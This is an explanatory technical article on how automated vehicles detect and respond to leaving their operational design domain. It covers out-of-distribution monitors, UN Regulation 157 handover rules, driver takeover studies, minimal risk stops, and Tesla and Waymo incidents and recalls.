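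Researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which they could do because they had assembled the test data and knew which images were unfamiliar. They ran 54 tests, using two kinds of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images combined with three standard image collections. In some tests, the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no category for, so its answers were bound to be wrong. Even in these tests, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

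The share of errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In an invented example, a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and all unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch 500 of 525 errors if half of 1,000 inputs were unfamiliar, but only 10 of about 60 if ten were. Ordinary operation is probably closer to the second case, so a test set full of unfamiliar images can make an OOD monitor look far more useful than it would be in practice.

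Guérin and colleagues also point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened images by a factor of two, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. It fell to 55% at a factor of three and 38% at a factor of four. Anyone building a test set has to decide how much brightening makes an image out-of-distribution, whereas the network's answer is usually either right or wrong. Their experiments also showed that the choice of test affects which of two monitors appears better.

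These are good reasons not to accept an OOD score as evidence that a monitor catches errors, but there is still a case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Engineers need test examples with known answers to measure how well a monitor catches errors, and they have none for conditions that nobody foresaw. A model-scope monitor may also fail together with the model, as it did under severe noise.

The certificate states a limit on how often version V fails in domain D, based on evidence from inputs like those in the tests. The model may answer a very different input correctly, but the safety case gives no grounds to expect it. An OOD monitor helps keep the system where the evidence applies, and a model-scope monitor reduces the failure rate there, so neither can substitute for the other.

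The tolerable number of needless rejections depends on what happens after an alarm. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is rare. That reasoning doesn't apply to undamaged images, on which their OOD monitor rejected 150 correct results per 1,000.

### Monitors that predict an exit

An alarm that sounds only once conditions are bad may come too late. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train monitors that warn in advance. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller corrects the steering.

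Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations in which they varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. They turned the recordings into a monitor in four steps:

1. Keep only information that would be available and reliable in operation. For this monitor they used the weather and the time, but not the camera image, since the monitor is there to catch failures of the camera system.
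2. Cut the recordings into short segments, so that the monitor doesn't depend on events long past.
3. Label each segment by what happened later. They skipped five time steps, to leave time to react, and called the segment safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the next ten.
4. Train a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label from the segment. They adjusted the training to favour false alarms over missed dangers.

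The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather. In those conditions the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors, and in most simulations the aircraft left the runway. Under heavy cloud, when there was no shadow, the monitor raised far fewer alarms.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often drifted off the centreline near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered it. The researchers added information about skid marks and trained a second monitor on segments of ten time steps. After ten steps over skid marks, the second monitor switched control to a simulated human pilot, who steered back to the centre. It returned control to TaxiNet once the marks ended.

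The researchers illustrate these results with example runs and don't give error rates for the monitors. The second monitor also worked only because someone had noticed the skid marks and added them to its inputs, so people using the method still have to think of the right conditions. A real aircraft would need to get that information from something other than the camera, perhaps a runway survey.

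An advantage of decision trees is that engineers can read them. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) used them to refine the domain of a self-parking car from simulations. Some of the resulting rules look wrong. At over 57 km/h in very heavy rain, they put the car inside its domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better. The tree probably learned a coincidence in the simulation data. A person can spot this by reading the rules, but would have little chance of finding it in a neural network.

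Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, search automatically for cases where a learned monitor is wrong and use them to improve it. This kind of search can find faults but can't prove that there are none. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) notes that such testing gives much weaker guarantees than its own method, which checks the monitor mathematically against a probabilistic model of the system. The stronger guarantee holds only as far as that model matches the real system.

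### What to rebuild when the model is replaced

An update to the model affects each monitor differently, depending on what engineers built it from.

| Monitor | Built from | New model, same training data | New model, different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD rules | The domain description | Keep the rules, recheck the limits | Keep the rules, recheck the limits |
| OOD limits on image properties | The training images | Keep | Refit |
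| Boxes around features | The features of one model | Rebuild | Rebuild |
| Learned predictor, as for TaxiNet | Simulations with one model | Rerun and retrain | Rerun and retrain |

The rules on position and attitude use nothing from the model, so they run unchanged after a model update, but their limits may need revision. DLR's team chose 20 to 50 m partly because of the training images it had, and a new detector might work up to 70 m or only up to 40 m.

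*Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, 2025) describes another monitor that doesn't depend on the model. Experts write a catalogue of known traffic situations as logical formulas, and software flags any situation that matches none of them. The monitor is meant to select which data a test car should record. The catalogue's entries have to be narrow to be useful. One entry in the example catalogue covers any situation in which the car is in the left lane of a two-lane motorway, so the software would not flag an overturned lorry ahead of a car in that lane.

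Limits on brightness and the other image properties come from the training images, so they stay valid if engineers train a new model on the same set. Fine-tuning adds images, and refitting the limits to include them can make the monitor accept scenes unlike any in training. If the new images show roadworks at night, the wider brightness limits will also admit every other kind of night-time scene. The limits also cannot reveal a regression. If fine-tuning makes the model worse on ordinary streets at noon, the monitor will still accept those streets because they resemble the original training images.

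Engineers have to rebuild the boxes each time they retrain the model, because retraining changes what the features mean. A value of 0.7 that went with a clear runway in the old model may go with an empty field in the new one. With the old boxes, the monitor might reject nearly everything, which operators would notice. Or it might accept errors that happen to fall inside a box, and operators might miss them. Rebuilding takes fairly little work, since engineers only need to run the labelled training images through the new model.

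The TaxiNet monitor could go out of date unnoticed when the network changes, because its inputs are the weather, the time and the state of the runway, none of which depends on the network. In earlier work, researchers had retrained the network on images from clear afternoons, which removed the problem with shadows. If the old monitor were used with the retrained network, it would keep raising needless alarms every sunny afternoon and would give no warning of any new weakness that retraining had introduced.

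After a model update, even a monitor that needs no rebuilding needs new measurements, because the model's output f(x) appears in all three metrics. Suppose an update halves the runway model's errors evenly across all images. The ODD monitor rejects the same 205 images per 1,000, but it catches 23 errors instead of 46 and rejects 182 correct results instead of 159. A safety case that kept the old figures would overstate the number of errors caught by a factor of two.

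## What a vehicle does when it leaves its domain

An alarm from a monitor helps only if the car can then do something safe. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* treats this as part of the safety case, because a manufacturer may limit its argument to one operating domain only if it shows that the system will not drive outside it.

A car near the edge of its domain can take another route, restrict itself to a smaller one, slow down, ask a person to drive, or stop. The table shows who is responsible for each response.

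| Response | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take another route | Driver | Driver or system | System or fleet operator |
| Narrow the domain | Driver, by switching the system off | System | System |
| Slow down | Driver, sometimes with the system's help | System | System |
| Ask a person to drive | The system may switch off suddenly | System, with time to respond | Optional, but safety cannot depend on it |
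| Stop | Driver | System, if the driver doesn't respond | System |

The SAE scale doesn't require a Level 3 system to reach a minimal risk condition in every case, as García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*. But United Nations rules require Level 3 lane-keeping systems to stop the car if the driver ignores a transition demand.

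### Routing, narrowing and slowing

Routing can avoid conditions that are tied to a place and known before the trip. If a car's domain excludes tunnels, the navigation system can choose a route without one. A taxi operator can also refuse a trip when the forecast is bad. But a car already on a motorway may have few alternatives. If the next exit is 10 km away, a car at 130 km/h needs more than four and a half minutes to reach it.

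The car can also narrow its domain while driving. Colwell (2018), in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that a car keep a description of its domain in software and change it to match what the car can still do. If a car loses the radar covering the lane to its left, it can no longer change lanes safely, but it may still be able to follow a single lane to the next exit. The software therefore removes lane changes from the domain instead of shutting everything down. Colwell built the system on a research car at the University of Waterloo to show that it could work.

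*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes a related idea, the micro-ODD, which is a small extra domain that covers rare conditions and in which the car has fewer abilities. For example, a car might be allowed to drive in freezing weather, but only slowly. Unlike Colwell's restrictions, which respond to a fault in the car, a micro-ODD responds to a change outside it.

Both ideas make the certificate more complicated. Showing that an undamaged car is safe in its full domain doesn't show that a damaged car is safe in a smaller one, so each restricted domain needs its own evidence. Ten components that can each work or fail give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Engineers can group many of these, since several faults may rule out the same manoeuvre. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture (2026)* suggests separating faults after which the car must keep driving with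 reduced abilities from faults after which it only has to stop.

Slowing down is often the easiest way to stay inside a domain, because many limits depend on speed. A car may also need to slow down before it reaches any limit. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a car following another on a motorway when rain begins. German learner drivers are taught to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 65 m at 130 km/h. Suppose that on the wet road the automated car can brake at only 4 m/s² after a half-second delay, while the vehicle ahead, with better tyres, can brake at 6 m/s². The automated car needs about 181 m to stop and the other needs 109 m, so the gap should be at least 72 m. The 65 m gap, which was safe before the rain, is now 7 m too short.

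For this situation, Fraunhofer's researchers set one threshold for the braking ability the car needs to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and another for how long the car may take to become safe again. If the car can't meet both, it should begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, the sequence of steering and braking that brings it to a minimal risk condition.

### The handover rules in UN Regulation 157

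*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a Level 3 lane-keeping system must hand over to the driver. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

The handover goes through these stages:

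1. The system issues a transition demand and switches off films or other entertainment on the car's own screens. It keeps driving and may slow down.
2. If the driver hasn't responded, the system makes the warning more insistent after 4 seconds at the latest.
3. If there is still no response, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s².
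4. The car stops in the least risky place it can reach and the system switches off. The driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

The car may start the manoeuvre immediately if it or the system has a severe fault. It may also briefly brake harder than 4.0 m/s² to get the driver's attention. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the regulation, the first four supplements to this version deal with other matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports that a further supplement, due for a vote in March 2027, mainly concerns cars whose systems work in several countries.

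The system also has to check that someone is able to respond before an emergency arises. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If the driver is still unavailable 15 seconds after a warning, the system must issue a transition demand. It must issue the demand much sooner if the driver leaves the seat or unbuckles the seat belt.

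### How far ahead the edge must be known

For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the United Nations rules require the car to issue its takeover demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. The minimum distance follows from the 10 seconds allowed for a response and the braking limit.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 m each second, or about 361 m in 10 seconds. It then needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. With a = 4 m/s², that is 36.1² / 8 ≈ 163 m, so the system must identify the edge of its domain about 524 m ahead. The table gives the same calculation for the two speed limits that Drive Pilot had in Germany.

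| Speed | 10-second handover | Stopping at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The regulation lets the car slow down during the handover. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s² for the whole 10 seconds, it covers 311 m and slows to 94 km/h. It then needs another 85 m to stop, so the total distance falls from 524 m to 396 m. A Level 4 car doesn't have to wait for a driver and could stop from 130 km/h in 163 m, if there is somewhere suitable to stop.

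A map can give half a kilometre of warning about the end of a motorway, but not about roadworks that crews set up an hour ago. The car has to detect those itself, so the warning distance depends on the road. In *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios*, Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026) tried a camera-based detector on a straight approach and on roadworks that appeared suddenly after a turn. They report that it could detect the edge of the domain in advance, but they evaluated it only qualitatively.

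The regulation lists roadworks and bad weather as unplanned events, for which the system has to ask the driver to take over only when it detects them. The driver may then have no time for an orderly takeover. If a car at 130 km/h first detects roadworks from 200 m away, it will reach them in 5.5 seconds unless it slows down. From 100 m, it would have to brake at 6.5 m/s² at once to stop in time, and the regulation counts anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. During the 10 seconds allowed for a takeover, the system must keep driving and be able to stop for a blocked lane, so a collision in that time isn't excused.

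Sudden rain causes a different problem, because the car may already be in it by the time it detects that the rain is too heavy. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to drive for another 10 seconds and then brake for 9 more in conditions its engineers did not design it for. The stopping distance may also increase. On packed snow, where a car might decelerate at only 2 m/s², braking from 130 km/h would take 326 m instead of 163 m.

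The SAE standard lets a system operate briefly outside its domain after a rapid change such as bad weather or obscured lane markings, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. A manufacturer therefore needs a margin between the conditions in which the system asks for help and those in which it fails. For example, if a car becomes unreliable at 10 mm of rain an hour, its domain might have to end at 5 mm. How large the margin should be depends on the car and on how much heavier the rain can get during those 19 seconds.

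### How quickly and how well people take over

The 10-second rule assumes that most drivers can take over in that time. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, combined 129 studies. Mean takeover times in its 520 cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025). A driver who matched that average would act with more than 7 of the 10 seconds left.

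However, Liang and colleagues found that the times typically have a long tail, with some drivers needing much longer than the average. In one of the studies they reviewed, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than that would need about 8 seconds, leaving only 2 of the 10 seconds to deal with whatever caused the alarm.

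Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more warning. When they had 5 seconds before the system reached its limit, they took over in 2.1 seconds on average. With 7 seconds, they took 2.9. The studies in the review recommended total warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated from these studies that the recommended warning exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds on average. Adding the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds gives a total of about 8.7 seconds, close to the UN's minimum of 10.

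A much longer warning isn't necessarily safer, because drivers may take it for a false alarm if they see nothing wrong. In one study, though, older participants preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a suitable margin. This could help slow drivers when the edge of the domain is known well in advance, but it can't give them more time before unexpected roadworks.

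Drivers who take over quickly may also drive worse. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with stronger acceleration and braking, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. A dangerous situation might cause both the quick reactions and the crashes, but a short takeover time is still poor evidence of a safe takeover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving (2024)* similarly reports that some warning designs made drivers react faster but act less well. Drivers also need time to settle into steady driving after their first action, and most studies don't measure that time.

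The driver's ability seems to matter too. In *Highly automated driving (2025)*, working memory was the most important predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A car can detect whether its driver is looking at the road, but measuring working memory would be much harder.

The evidence conflicts on how traffic and urgency affect takeover times. In the 51-study analysis, heavier traffic was associated with shorter takeover times, but one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues found that drivers took about a second longer in dense traffic than in light traffic. Urgent requests were associated with longer takeover times in the 51-study analysis, while Liang and colleagues describe urgent situations as generally producing faster responses. The studies differ in their warnings, tasks and definitions of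 urgency, so a manufacturer can't safely apply a single figure from the literature to its own car.

Many of the experiments also took place in simulators. Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably quick because they were testing the cars and watching the road. An owner who has been watching a film for forty minutes may be slower than either group, particularly after months without a transition demand. The studies are therefore evidence that 10 seconds is enough for most alert people to start driving, but much weaker evidence that those people will then handle the situation safely.

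### Why a stopped car may not be safe

If the driver doesn't respond, or if there is no driver, the car has to stop. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a car to begin this manoeuvre, including flash ice, local fog and roadworks. The stopped state is called a "minimal risk condition", but the name can be misleading, because the smallest risk available may still be too large. Fog, for example, may force the car to stop when other drivers are least able to see it.

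Where a car stops matters most on motorways, because the difference in speed between a stopped car and other traffic is greatest there. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane generally unsafe and say there should be strong pressure to move the car to the hard shoulder or back into traffic. But moving it may increase the danger. A faulty car could swerve into the next lane, or a remote operator could lose the connection halfway. Other drivers may also have adjusted to a stationary car and not expect it to move.

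Even a controlled stop can cause a crash. In earlier work, members of Brettin's team simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that braking in a straight line was unsafe under their assumptions.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that a car needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because different faults leave it with different abilities. A car with working steering and sensors might continue to a car park, while one that has lost most of its sensors might have to stop in its lane. García and colleagues give a ranking based on work by BSI, from lowest to highest risk:

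1. a designated parking area
2. a lay-by
3. a hard shoulder
4. a soft shoulder
5. a side road
6. a bus or cycle lane
7. a traffic lane that the car blocks completely

The car can't simply choose the highest place on the list, because it may have to drive farther to reach it, possibly in the conditions that caused the alarm. The total risk of a choice is roughly

risk of getting there + (risk per minute while stopped × minutes stopped).

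As an invented example, suppose stopping in the lane carries 1 unit of risk plus 2 for each minute the car stays there, while reaching the shoulder carries 5 units plus 0.2 for each minute of waiting. If help arrives after 2 minutes, the total risks are about equal, at 5 units for the lane and 5.4 for the shoulder. After 30 minutes, they are 61 and 11. Whether a stop is acceptable therefore depends partly on the company's recovery service. According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues would judge a minimal risk condition by how dangerous the position is, how often cars resort to it and how readily they can get out of it.

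Kröger and Brettin also conclude that the manufacturer should perhaps exclude a road from the operating domain if a car can drive safely along it but has nowhere acceptable to stop. A long bridge without a shoulder might meet the domain's limits on road type and weather but fail this test. Road authorities could solve part of the problem by building places to stop. García and colleagues propose refuge lanes beside the hard shoulder and "safe harbours", small parking areas on unused land at interchanges. These would need enough room for several cars, since one cloudburst can take every automated car on a motorway out of its domain at once.

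A remote operator may be able to spare a Level 4 car a long stop, for example by guiding it through roadworks it can't handle alone. Brettin and colleagues warn that if the connection fails partway through, the operator loses control of the car while it is outside the domain in which its own system can be relied on to stop safely. They propose allowing remote help only where the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, using a system built for that purpose. Stopping safely in the roadworks would take less ability than driving through them, but the car would still need to be able to do it alone.

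### Driver assistance without an enforced domain

A Level 3 system under UN Regulation 157 must not switch on unless the road and weather are suitable. Level 2 systems have often had no such restriction. The manufacturer may describe the intended conditions in the owner's manual and leave the driver to follow them.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry that was turning left across a divided highway. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver was killed. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which was not designed to detect traffic crossing in front of the car. Tesla's manual recommended the steering function for limited-access roads, where vehicles enter and leave by slip roads and none cross. The highway had ordinary junctions, but the software still let the driver use Autopilot there.

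The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reported on the crash in September 2017. It blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by allowing the driver to stop paying attention for long periods and to use the system in ways the company warned against. The board recommended that Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo add safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a way to verify that manufacturers did so.

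Five of the companies replied that they were working on the recommendation. Tesla had not formally replied by February 2020. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla told the crash investigators that domain limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

Tesla's argument has some basis in the SAE scale, which makes a Level 2 driver responsible for watching the road everywhere. But a driver who sees a lorry ahead can't tell that the software won't react to it. The car can at least use a map to check whether a road has junctions. Since 2017, General Motors has restricted its Super Cruise system to roads it has mapped. Such a restriction would have prevented the use of Autopilot at Williston, though it wouldn't keep the driver attentive.

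In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks to the steering function, including more checks when it was used off limited-access highways. The update did not block the function on those roads. In April 2024, after more crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were sufficient.

The United States still has no federal safety standard that requires manufacturers to confine Level 2 systems to their design conditions, so following the NTSB's recommendation remains voluntary in 2026. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autopilot's steering function in new cars in the United States and Canada, but it still sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that drivers can use on city streets as well as motorways. Limiting that system by road type would do little to restrict it, but limiting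 it by visibility might. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes that happened while the system was in use in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian.

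## Robotaxis at the edge of their domain: a blackout, floods and roadworks

Tesla could argue that the driver decides where Autopilot is suitable. Waymo's taxis have no human driver, so Waymo has to make that decision through the car's software, its remote staff and its rules on when and where to run the fleet. Between December 2025 and May 2026, these arrangements failed in a power cut, in floods and at freeway roadworks.

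The floods and the roadworks led to recalls. A US recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the federal regulator, NHTSA, that its product has a safety defect, and a plan to fix it. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can carry out the plan itself, often by changing software or maps.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that it may go. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer.

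Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, testified that the cars had few problems early in the blackout but that requests overloaded the remote staff as it went on into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 829 cars driving in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car.

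According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quoted a company representative describing a "small number of instances". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves.

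A backlog like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. In an invented example, 20 employees who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long, but if 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach anyone.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, noticed in images from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He also suspected that Waymo had no good way to sort and assign requests when there were too many, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry.

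Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed any of this. If each of 829 cars independently had a 1% chance of being stuck at a given moment, about eight would be stuck at once, and almost never more than 25. But the cars all depended on the same remote team, so one car's request lengthened the wait for the next. A limit on how often a single car fails is therefore a poor guide to how many cars can fail together.

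The operating domain in Waymo's permit doesn't address this either, because it describes one car's surroundings. ISO's scheme for describing domains includes the vehicle's data connection, but a car can have a perfect connection to a team that is too busy to answer. A company could add a condition for this, such as sending no more cars into an area when the team takes longer than 30 seconds to answer on average.

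Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars asked for help as Waymo had designed them to, but that design was part of the problem. The confirmations had worked in smaller outages but had become a weakness, partly because there were more cars. Waymo said it had introduced them as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively.

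Requiring fewer confirmations shortens queues but gives people fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. Even if all 7,000 crossings were safe, we could conclude from the 3/n rule, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less than about once in 2,300 crossings. Another blackout of the same size could still produce three failures. A person also approved some of the 7,000 crossings, so those are weaker evidence about cars that cross without approval.

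An earthquake could be much worse. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle one well. Smith points out that if a power cut also took down wireless communications, the cars could not get remote help. In his view, a system that waits for help by stopping in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. He has pushed SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

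### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

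The car detected the water but responded incorrectly. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 40 m to stop from 40 mph, so it can stop in time if it detects the water from further away. It still has to determine whether to stop, since most wet patches are harmless.

Let p be the probability that the water is too deep. Stopping is the better choice when

p × (harm of driving in) > (1 − p) × (harm of an unnecessary stop).

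If driving into deep water is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop once the probability that the water is deep exceeds about 1%. An unnecessary stop does more harm on a fast road, where the car behind may hit the taxi, so the threshold is higher there. This may be why the recall concerned only higher-speed roads, although the recall report does not give a cause.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing what the report calls the "approved scope of operation". The company used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further conditions in which a car was more likely to meet a flooded fast road. All 3,791 affected cars had these restrictions four days before Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

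A month later, the restrictions failed to keep cars out of floods in Atlanta. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell there during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Waymo said streets flooded before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood alert, one of the inputs to Waymo's weather monitoring. An empty car got stuck and needed recovery, and "a handful" of others were held up.

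Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was one of the passengers that day. Her car got stuck three times, first when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for several minutes before getting out on its own. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

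Her account suggests a second problem. The defect in the recall was that cars slowed for water but didn't stop. A car that enters a flooded road at normal speed has either failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless. One passenger's account isn't enough to tell which, but if the car didn't detect the water, improving its response to detected water would not help.

After pausing its service in San Antonio, Waymo also paused it in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, then reopened in Atlanta a week later. It is unclear whether the recall has a final remedy. NHTSA wrote in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the remedy was under development, and it required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Waymo was still working on software updates on 21 May.

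During a storm on 18 November, a Waymo on Oak Street in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Stopping was safer than driving into the water, which the San Antonio car had done. But the recall concerned faster roads, so this stop is little evidence that Waymo has fixed the defect.

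CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area that day. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of incidents compiled from press reports, states that Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet. If so, Waymo expected the storm and some of its cars still ended up on flooded streets.

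### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway trips in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by the company, describes two groups of incidents in the following spring:

- In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, cars failed to recognise signs that closed freeway ramps and drove past them into planned roadworks. This happened six times, five of them on the same day.
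- In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

The report attributes the Bay Area incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the roadworks. A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better perception, whereas one that recognises it but still steers between the cones, perhaps to keep clear of a slow lorry, needs a different ranking of dangers. The "and/or" leaves open how many of the seven cars had each fault.

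Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. On 16 June it began installing software meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in roadworks. The company also improved how it identified planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. A press report on the later California ban dated the return of freeway trips to late July, perhaps because passenger service resumed after the first drives.

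The new software did not solve the problem. Recall documents quoted in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Days later, California issued an order against driverless freeway trips. Waymo also stopped them elsewhere. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The new recall covers 4,488 cars. Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

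The recall documents list 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. These counts are not enough to judge whether the June software helped, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the first report mentions "other events" that it doesn't count. Judging that would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

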